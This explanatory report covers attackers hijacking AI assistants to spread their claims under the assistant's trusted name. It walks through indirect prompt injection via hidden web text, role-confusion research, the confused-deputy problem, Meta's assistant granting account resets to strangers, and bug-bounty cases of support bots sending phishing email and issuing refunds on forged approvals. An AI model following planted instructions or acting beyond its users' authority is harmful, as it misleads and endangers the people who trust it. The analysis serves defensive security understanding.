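# Hijacking trusted AI agents to spread an attacker's message under their name

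## How an attacker's words come out under an AI assistant's name

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, answers people under a known name using a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some attacks make an assistant state, post or recommend what an outsider wants, and readers attribute the result to the assistant because only its name appears on the answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies such attacks as "integrity violations" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI and warns that they let attackers "weaponize the trust" that users place in these systems.

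The attacker wants people to believe a claim or accept some content. The assistant produces the words, and the audience, which may be one user or the whole public, reads them. The operator is the company or person that deploys the assistant under its own name, and the developer trained the model; often the two are the same firm. An assistant that can also act, for example by posting, sending email or changing an account, is an AI agent.

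### An invented case

Suppose a company sells an electric heater that regulators have recalled because its cord overheats. The company adds a paragraph to the product page in white letters on a white background, so shoppers cannot see it but software that reads the page can. In that paragraph, the company tells AI systems to present the heater as the safest in its class and to leave out the recall.

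Some weeks later Marta, who has never heard of the company, asks her assistant which of three heaters she can leave on in a child's bedroom. The assistant searches the web, opens several pages, including the company's, and recommends the recalled heater. Marta buys it. She also pastes the answer into a group chat for parents at her son's school and says she checked with the assistant. The other parents never see the product page, so as far as they can tell, a service with no stake in heaters researched the question and reached its own conclusion.

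Marta would have discounted the same claim if she had seen it in the company's advertising, but it gained credibility by reaching her through a trusted AI assistant. Authority laundering means passing content through a trusted AI so that it gets credibility or acceptance it would not have coming from the attacker. Marta's case is invented, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns of a similar one, in which hidden instructions in an apartment listing make an assistant recommend that listing regardless of the user's stated preferences.

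### What the model receives

The user's question, which people usually call the prompt, is often a small part of the text a language model receives. Before it comes the system prompt, which The Verge, in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, describes as instructions that developers use to direct a chatbot's responses. Most users never see one, though xAI, the company behind Grok, publishes those for its assistant and for the @grok bot, which people on the social network X summon by tagging it in a post. The context window is all the text the model can take into account at once. It holds the system prompt, the conversation so far, the newest message, and whatever the surrounding software has fetched.

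The heater company's text reaches the model through web retrieval, in which the assistant's software runs a search, picks some pages and copies their text into the context window. The model received the one line Marta typed together with several pages of other people's writing, including the white paragraph.

Tools are functions outside the model that its output can trigger, such as running a search or sending an email. NIST describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts the model, uses the output to choose and call a function, and feeds the result back into the next prompt. Each pass through the loop can bring in more text from strangers. OpenAI says in its guidance on designing agents that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Security engineers tend to worry about sinks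 like payments and private files, but an attacker who only wants people to believe something can use a plain text reply, which every assistant can produce.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, as in Marta's case, the text is in material that the model reads, and the attacker takes no part in the conversation. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of indirect injection.

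A page can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. In August 2026 a reader told Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, that an exploit he had written about was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison (2026) agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". If the heater company had filled the web with fake reviews and left out the white paragraph, its attack would also have contained no instructions, only false statements for the assistant to repeat.

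### Why nothing enforces the boundary

The white paragraph was part of a web page that the assistant had opened for information. The model could act on it as an order because the system joins outside data to the developer's prompt, and whoever writes that data can put instructions in it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

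David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one. The post compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command first so that the database engine can never execute what the visitor typed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this defence does not carry over to prompt injection. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but English has no grammar of that kind, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

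Developers label the parts of the context window to mark which text comes from the system, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how the model represents those labels internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The probe assigned the model's reasoning passages to the reasoning role with 85 percent probability when the labels were correct, 83 percent when there were no labels, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was wrongly labelled as the user's. The role the probe detected depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its label.

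Models don't obey every command they read. In the same study, ordinary planted instructions to leak a file worked in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on the OpenAI models tested, except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked in 26 percent. Marta's assistant might well have ignored the white paragraph. But this resistance is a tendency learned in training, and it varies with the attack. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where they measured the most.

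Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training inside the shared pipeline can turn the tendency into a guarantee. Part of their proof concerns an ideal guesser who looks at one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The guesser's lowest possible error rate is

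P* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce the same spread of representations) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the guesser still errs 5 percent of the time. Only at exactly 1 does the error vanish.

Some overlap between the vectors for trusted and untrusted text is certain at the model's input, because a word like "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. The assumption is plausible given how often attacks succeed, but the result depends on it. The theorem covers control decisions, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool, but not whether a sentence in an answer is true. It also exempts designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, for instance by processing them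 in separate encoders or by leaving permissions to a program outside the model.

The boundary is missing because of how developers now build models. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, calls this "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" and thinks a solution needs new basic science. The lack of a boundary also helps make the models useful. Old telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could get free calls by whistling, and the phone companies eventually moved the signals elsewhere. Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, points out that developers can't do the same with models, because people want the data to change how a model behaves. If web pages could not influence an assistant, it could not use them to tell Marta about heaters. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently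 confusable deputy", a phrase that goes back to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler misusing its own permissions on a user's behalf.

### What the attacker borrows

The term "authority laundering" comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered images so that commercial models perceived something different from what people saw. They distinguish two things an attacker can borrow from an assistant.

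Epistemic authority is the credibility an audience gives to what the assistant asserts, and the heater company used this credibility. An assistant has compliance authority when its willingness to handle content is treated as a sign that the content is permitted. Suppose a platform's assistant agrees to turn a photograph into a cartoon, and the platform hosts the cartoon because the assistant agreed to make it. An attacker who gets a forbidden photograph past the assistant has then gotten it approved, even though the assistant asserted nothing.

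Both kinds of authority depend on the model's reputation. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attacker can launder epistemic authority only through a model that people think is honest, and compliance authority only through one they think is safe. Making assistants more reliable therefore also makes them more worth hijacking.

On their account, an attack succeeds when the output serves the attacker's goal and the observer sees nothing wrong. They define the second condition more generally as the observer being unable to tell the exchange, both question and answer, from a reference the attacker has chosen. For Marta, the reference is an ordinary product recommendation. If the answer had opened by mentioning hidden instructions on a seller's page, the attack would have failed even with the heater the attacker wanted at the top. The reference is different when the attacker seeks compliance authority.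 In that case, the human audience is supposed to recognise the forbidden picture, and only the model fails to recognise it.

Zhang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their definition. An injected instruction changes what the model does, whereas with their altered images it still answers honestly, but about something it has misperceived. This difference matters to a defender, since training a model to refuse bad instructions doesn't help when there is no instruction. But an audience member like Marta cannot tell which happened and would trust the answer equally either way, so it makes sense to use the term for both.

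### Four things it resembles

A fake account that copies an assistant's name and logo also exploits the assistant's reputation, but the assistant didn't write the words, and anyone who checks the account can expose the fraud. But if Marta checked everything about her answer, including the app, the login and the company behind it, she would find it all genuine.

The comparison with deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings or pictures of people doing things they never did, fails for a similar reason. A deepfake deceives people about whether something happened, whereas here the assistant really did recommend the heater and people are deceived about what led it to do so. Even in the image attacks of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker barely changes the picture but corrupts how the model interprets it.

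Assistants also make false or ugly statements with no attacker involved. Willison quotes xAI's explanation of one such episode, in which Grok 4 was asked for its surname, had none, and searched the web, where it picked up a viral meme about it having called itself "MechaHitler". By that account, nobody had planted the meme to trick it. The heater company used the same route from web page to answer deliberately, and an outsider who sees only the answer may be unable to tell whether anyone intended it. Another episode is harder to classify. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after a change to them that it called unauthorized. Someone did alter what came out under Grok's name, but they used the operator's own access and didn't need to fool the model.

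Jailbreaks get a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing jailbreaks, which target the safety filters in the model itself, with prompt injection, which targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. For this report, it matters more who reads the output. A person who coaxes a chatbot into writing something vile and reads it alone knows how it came about, so nobody is misled. If the bot replies in public threads, the same coaxing puts the words before everyone in the thread. A private jailbreak can also mislead people later if the requester crops out the prompt and posts the answer as the assistant's own opinion.

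### Four ways in

An attacker who wants that heater praised can use the prompt, asking a public bot a question worded so that its reply contains the claim. The attacker can also plant text, as the company did, by putting instructions in a page, email or document that the assistant reads for somebody else. A third method is to poison the assistant's sources by putting false reviews or invented test results, without any instructions, on pages it is likely to retrieve. The attacker can also alter the product photo so slightly that shoppers notice nothing but the model describes a better heater.

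## The confused deputy: from a 1988 compiler to AI agents

Programs were using their privileges for the wrong person long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article in *Operating Systems Review*, gave the problem its name. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The article describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

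### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Tymshare's staff had changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and save them in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory.

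The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write to it. Since the compiler had the license and BILL was in its home directory, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

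Every check passed, because the customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But the operating system never checked whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL, and that check would have failed.

Hardy finds a flaw in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject any output file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject everything in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some people might have legitimate access to the directory. It could reject BILL by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written. In Hardy's view, it became wrong when staff granted the license, and they could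 have noticed this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

He traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. It ran with the customer's rights, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. It needed the customer's rights to write the debugging output and the license to write the statistics. But it could not specify which authority to use when opening a file, and the operating system accepted either.

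### A right that travels with the request

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its authorities. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs had privileges beyond file access. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

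He came to prefer a remedy called a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The compiler has a capability for STAT from the start, the customer hands it another for the debugging file, and it uses each for its own job. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, and typing its name has no effect because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

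UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how the remedy works in Unix. When a Unix program opens a file, it gets a number that represents the open file, and it can pass that number to another program. A small launcher with limited rights of its own opens the debugging file and passes the number to the compiler. A program can't gain access to a new file by guessing numbers.

Hardy later built an operating system, KeyKOS, entirely on capabilities. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than their conventional equivalents and performed well, though he was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS and so not a neutral judge. Most mainstream systems kept their access lists, which record who may use each file. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes part of the resistance to academic tribalism and engineers' wariness of novelty. Rajani,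 Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different.

Capabilities stop a customer from giving a program rights that the customer doesn't have. But a program that holds several capabilities may still use the wrong one if someone's input can affect the choice. The compiler's code prevented this by fixing which capability to use for each job, while an AI agent has no such code.

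### The same mistake in the browser

Cross-site request forgery is the best-known confused deputy attack on the web. Suppose Marta, the parent from the heater example, has logged in to her bank. The bank's site has given her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so she doesn't have to log in again. She then opens an attacker's page in another tab. Code in that page makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money, and the browser attaches the cookie as usual. The bank finds a valid cookie and makes the transfer. The attacker never learns her password or sees the cookie.

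Here the browser is the deputy. It has Marta's authority but also acts on the code of whatever page she has open. The cookie identifies whose browser sent the request, and the bank wrongly treats that as proof that Marta wanted the transfer.

Web developers fixed this by putting a long random value, called a token, in the bank's forms and rejecting any request without it. Browsers don't let one site's code read another site's pages, so the attacker cannot copy the token. The token works much like Hardy's capability because it comes only with requests that started from the bank's form, whereas a cookie is sent regardless of who caused the request. Some browsers now also withhold cookies by default from many requests that other sites trigger.

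### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced it was rolling out an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram. Besides answering questions, the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, at first on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts, starting with select cases in the US and Canada.

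On the last weekend of May, hackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Instructions for the method were circulating on Telegram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* describes a video in which a hacker asks Meta's AI assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. Krebs on Security reports that the assistant then sent that address a one-time code, which let the hacker reset the password.

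Meta's version is slightly different. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system sent password reset links to addresses unconnected to the account because it failed to check the address a person gave against the one on file. The letter doesn't mention any change to the address on file. Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the AI-assisted tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". In both versions, a stranger who asked got the means to set a new password.

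The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and say the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, about six weeks later. The number of victims may be lower, since Meta says its count may include some owners who reset their own passwords. The count covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, because requiring a second proof of identity at login kept the hackers out even after a password reset. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it found the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users reported losing their accounts the day after a Meta spokesperson called the issue fixed.

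SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* calls this a classic confused deputy, and it closely resembles the Tymshare case. Tymshare's customer named a file that only the compiler could write to, and the hackers named accounts that only Meta's system and the owners could change. The main difference is that Tymshare didn't check the customer's own rights, while Meta intended to check users' rights and says that check failed.

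It is less clear that the AI was confused. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared such bots to human support staff, whom a caller can talk into granting access. That may be a fair warning about bots in general, but these hackers made a plain request and don't seem to have needed any persuasion. If Meta's description is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent out the same links, though Meta has an obvious interest in placing the fault outside its AI. Even if the model was partly at fault, the check on who owns an account belongs in ordinary code, because nobody can persuade ordinary code to skip it.

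The case also shows a limit of capabilities, which don't help when a system issues them to any stranger who asks. A password reset link is close to a capability because it identifies an account and lets whoever holds it change the password. Capabilities would have protected Tymshare because the customer would have had to supply one and couldn't.

The hackers used Meta's assistant only for its permissions. Anyone who believed that the Obama White House account had posted those images was relying on the account's name and probably didn't know an AI was involved.

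### Phishing from a company's own address

When a customer-service bot can send email, an attacker comes closer to being able to speak through it. Inti De Ceukelaire spoke about such bots at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs programs that pay outsiders to report security flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

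One company's chatbot could email people a transcript of their chat and continue the conversation by email. It identified people by the sender's address on their messages, without properly checking whether that address was forged. The researchers wrote to it under a customer's address and, with a simple prompt, got it to send that customer a phishing email. The email came from the company's real support address, so a customer who checked the sender would have seen nothing wrong.

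Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe other tricks. In one, the attacker writes a message that includes a fake quotation of an earlier approval from the support team. The company's software displays the quotation as a real message from staff, and the agent goes ahead with a $4,200 refund. In another, someone comments on a company's forum about a discount code that doesn't exist, and the support bot later cites the comment to customers as if it were company documentation. Having a human approve the agent's drafts may not help, because an attacker can send an email that looks different to the human than to the agent.

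Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the company in the phishing case or the model behind its bot, and they don't report how many bots they tried without success. Their findings show that such attacks worked on some deployed bots in 2026, but aren't enough to estimate how many bots are vulnerable.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a compiler

Whoever programmed Hardy's compiler knew, at each point where it wrote a file, whether the job was the customer's or Tymshare's, but had no way to tell the operating system. With the new command or with capabilities, they could tell it and permanently remove the confusion.

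An AI agent produces its next action from everything in its context window together. No line of code separates the user's purpose from a stranger's, so a programmer has nowhere to specify the right authority for each.

This is why David C, in his December 8, 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, separates language models from classical confused deputies. Developers can fix a classical one, but he argues that with a model they can only reduce how often someone confuses it and how much damage follows. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The recruiter has nothing like a parameterised query for the CV, because the model has to read it to score it.

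In David C's view, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and an organization that can't accept that risk may be better off not using a language model for the job. He compares the problem to SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are on course to build language models into most applications, and he warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they don't design for prompt injection. This wave could be worse, because a fix ended the earlier one and he doubts that prompt injection will have one.

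Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security software company, is more optimistic and presents capabilities as a powerful tool for managing confusable AI agents. The two positions are compatible as long as the capabilities are enforced outside the model, where they limit what a confused agent can reach. David C himself recommends a rule along these lines, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. The rule is that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. This involves the same choice between authorities as at Tymshare, but the surrounding system makes it instead of the model. Under this rule, a bot reading a message from an unverified stranger could not have reset anybody's password. Several current designs restrict agents in similar ways.

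### Permission and credibility

Under the same rule, Marta's assistant has only the heater company's privileges while it reads the company's page. The company can't spend her money or send email from her account, so the assistant can't either, which makes her safer. But the assistant still has to answer her question, and the company only needed to influence that answer.

The analogy with Hardy's compiler begins to weaken here, because the customer used the compiler's permission, while the heater company used the credibility of Marta's assistant. Tymshare's system could have caught the problem by checking whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL. It's hard to find a corresponding check for the heater. The company can call its heater the safest in its class on its own website, and although a regulator may object, access controls don't prevent the claim. Marta can ask a question, and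 the assistant can read public pages and reply to her. Capabilities could let the assistant answer Marta but not post to the parents' group chat. They couldn't ensure that its answers are true, because the right to reply to Marta covers false replies too.

Security teams seem to see it much the same way. Many chatbots will email a transcript of a chat, and an attacker can use this to send a phishing message without impersonating anyone. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would treat such a finding as informative rather than as a bug needing immediate attention. That makes sense if a security flaw means that someone got access to something they shouldn't have, since the bot was supposed to send transcripts. But the distinction makes little difference to a person who receives the phishing email and trusts the company's name on it.

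But the right to speak under a particular name is also a permission. An outsider can't post from the @grok account or send mail from a company's support address, and email authentication exists partly to enforce that. On this view, the name is a protected resource, like the file BILL that Tymshare's customer couldn't write to, and the attacker uses it through a deputy. This description fits the support bot better, and it suggests two fixes that don't depend on the bot recognizing a lie. The company could let the bot write only to customers whose identity it has verified, and could restrict it to approved wording when a message contains a link.

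The reply can be stretched to cover Marta's case as well. The heater company had no right to put its own paragraph into her conversation, but it effectively did so through the assistant. Rajani and colleagues relate freedom from confused deputy attacks to information flow integrity, which in its strict form means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted output. The assistant's answer clearly failed that standard, but so would an accurate answer based on an independent safety test if the assistant found the test on a website nobody had vetted.

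The heater company did lack a permission, but enforcing it strictly would also shut out honest sources that the assistant needs. Tymshare lost nothing by keeping customers out of the billing file, since no customer had a legitimate reason to write there. An assistant that searches the web has to let strangers influence its answers, and honest strangers reach it the same way the heater company did. Operators can limit the assistant to sources they have some reason to trust, but someone still has to judge which sources deserve that trust, and an access check can only enforce the judgment.

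Another difference is that the false answer about the heater harms Marta's family only if she believes it enough to buy the heater, whereas Tymshare lost its billing records regardless of what anyone believed. The damage an attacker can do this way therefore depends on how much people trust what an assistant tells them.

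## How far people believe what an AI assistant tells them

The heater company gains credibility from Marta's assistant only if she finds its claim more believable there than on the company's own page. For a claim X, the gain is a difference between two beliefs:

added belief = (belief in X after the assistant says it) − (belief in X after the attacker says it directly)

To use invented numbers, suppose the company claims that its heater is the safest in its class. Parents who read this on the company's page think it 30 percent likely to be true, and parents who hear it from an assistant think it 65 percent likely. The added belief is then 35 percentage points. If the added belief were zero, the hijacked assistant might still carry the claim to people who would never have opened the company's page, but an advertisement could do that too. Compliance authority is separate because it doesn't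 depend on anyone believing a claim.

Part of those 35 points may come from the assistant's wording rather than its name. Assistants rewrite what they find, and Marta's may have stated the claim more clearly than the company did or added reasons for it. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some parents the assistant's wording under the company's name. If those parents think the claim is 40 percent likely to be true, the wording accounts for 10 points and the name for 25.

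The gain also depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. A company willing to hide text on its website would probably also be willing to buy fake reviews. If fake reviews would have brought parents to 55 percent, hijacking the assistant gains the company only another 10 points.

Most of the experiments below compare people who saw an AI's message with people who saw either no message or a similar one from a human. A large effect in such an experiment shows that people listen to AI, but not that they would have listened less to the same message from the attacker.

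### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People's questions to AI assistants on X are public, so researchers can count them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants with bots on X. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total.

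The total number of requests differs between versions of the study. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reported almost 1.4 million requests, and the same 7.6 percent, from an earlier version. The figure of 1,671,841 comes from the February 2026 version. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version with a total of 1,555,275.

A request for a fact-check doesn't prove that the person trusts the answer. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort 47,899 such queries to Grok from January and February 2026, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot only to mock whoever wrote the post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8 percent of the users in its spring 2025 sample had called on Grok just once. It also found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone besides the person who asked, so an attacker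 who coaxes Grok into a public statement can't count on a large audience for the reply itself.

People who do want an answer often get little more than Grok's word. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave a verdict with no evidence. The median response time was 59 seconds. X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's, but only 3.3 percent of the posts that users asked Grok about ever displayed a note. Those notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

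Grok does not simply confirm whatever people ask about. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4 percent true. When Wack and Warren had a survey firm ask 1,000 US adults to guess that share, the median answer was in the 45 to 54 percent range.

Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. The September version, by Wack and Warren's account, used 188 posts and three hired professionals, and found almost no gap. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The two Grok figures may describe different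 systems. The February version distinguished the public bot from the versions of Grok that developers use through a programming interface, and found that the developer versions did about as well as the humans.

If professionals agree on only about six posts in ten, many of the posts probably have no clear verdict, and a bot can disagree with a fact-checker without being wrong. That is a weaker explanation for two other findings. In 13.6 percent of the posts that both bots rated, one called a claim true and the other called it false. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports, from the first version of the study, that the bots rated as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading.

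Renault and colleagues then tested whether such answers change people's beliefs, in a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. Reading the AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Reactions split along party lines when the researchers disclosed that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they disclosed that it came from Perplexity.

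An assistant's name can affect how people receive what it says, and the effect can vary by reader. The people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of Perplexity. Republicans are presumably also more willing to believe Grok. An attacker who hijacks it might therefore gain a lot of credibility with Republicans but little with Democrats, a difference that an average over both parties would hide. The name could even make Democrats less likely to believe the claim.

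### When the assistant is wrong

An attacker needs people to believe the assistant when it says something false. An early test of this used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 US participants 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, a third saw fact-checks by humans, and a fourth could choose whether to reveal ChatGPT's.

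ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it also called 4 of the 20 true ones false and was unsure about another 13. The share of people who believed the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among those who saw its fact-checks than among those who saw none. For the two false headlines it was unsure about, the share was 9.12 points higher, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean that the story might be true.

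Nobody had hijacked ChatGPT, but a reader couldn't have told its mistakes from planted ones. The 12.75 points are therefore a reasonable first estimate of the effect a false verdict from an AI could have in 2023, at least on a headline that people had no strong view about. The estimate rests on only four headlines, and it covers only making people doubt something true. Persuading them of something false may be harder or easier, but the experiment couldn't test that because ChatGPT never called a false headline true.

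Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a situation closer to that of a hijacked assistant. In their experiment, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. As in Marta's case, someone outside the conversation had decided what the AI would argue.

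The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model had argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than people whose model had argued against it, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards. An assistant's reputation may suffer once people find out that its answers were hijacked, but before then a misleading answer can apparently leave them more trusting than a correct one.

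Other results from the study limit what an attacker can expect. A later correction reversed the effect, but someone has to notice the falsehood first, and nobody in Marta's group chat has a reason to look for it. Large changes of mind were also more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one. Models that had argued against the conspiracy had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while those that had argued for it had little effect. People may therefore believe a false claim somewhat more but not pass it on the way Marta did.

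Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, refused almost entirely to do so. Such refusals should help against planted instructions, but less against false reviews or an altered photograph, which contain no instructions to refuse.

### Whether people discount AI

People may trust an AI more than a human or less, and *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible reason for each in fact-checking. People may think a machine is accurate at spotting the telltale features of fake news, or they may think it lacks the judgment needed to weigh evidence. When asked directly, people seem lukewarm. Participants in two samples in *Just the Facts* (2026) rated their trust in generative AI at 4.1 and 4.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

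That caution doesn't seem to make the messages much less persuasive. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three online experiments in which 3,978 participants read fact-checks labelled as either human work or AI-assisted. The fact-checks labelled AI-assisted still helped readers tell true claims from false ones. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 US residents read a message about a public policy, such as drug importation or the salaries of college athletes. The label on the message varied, and telling people that AI had written it didn't stop them from believing it. Legally requiring labels on AI-made text would therefore probably do little, by itself, to make people more careful.

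Removing the label also seems to change little. In *Just the Facts* and related studies, people discuss conspiracy theories with an AI that argues against them. One of the related studies, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations weaken belief in the theories even when participants think the AI is a human.

One reading of these results is that the content persuades people and the source hardly matters. If so, added belief is small, because the heater company could have published the assistant's arguments itself and done about as well. The other reading is that people treat an AI roughly as they treat a human expert. In that case added belief could be large, because people have more reason to trust an expert than a seller praising its own product. Chae and Tewksbury's experiments can't show which reading is right, because they compare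 AI with a human source that people also have reason to trust. That would require a comparison with a source people have reason to distrust.

Some results could mean that people discount information from an AI assistant. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's didn't improve it at all. But ChatGPT's fact-checks were also less informative, since it was wrong or unsure about 17 of the 20 true headlines. The researchers also told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but not when one came from humans. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to ChatGPT's name.

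Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The verdicts probably didn't cause this. People chose which headlines to check, and they may have checked the ones they were already inclined to believe.

The party split over Grok is better evidence of discounting, because it appeared when the researchers disclosed the assistant's name. But it concerns only one company's product, and disclosing Perplexity's name produced no similar split. People who distrust one assistant may not distrust AI in general. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) suggests that AI could do better than other kinds of fact-checking with Republicans, who often distrust fact-checkers.

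### Trust that assistants have earned

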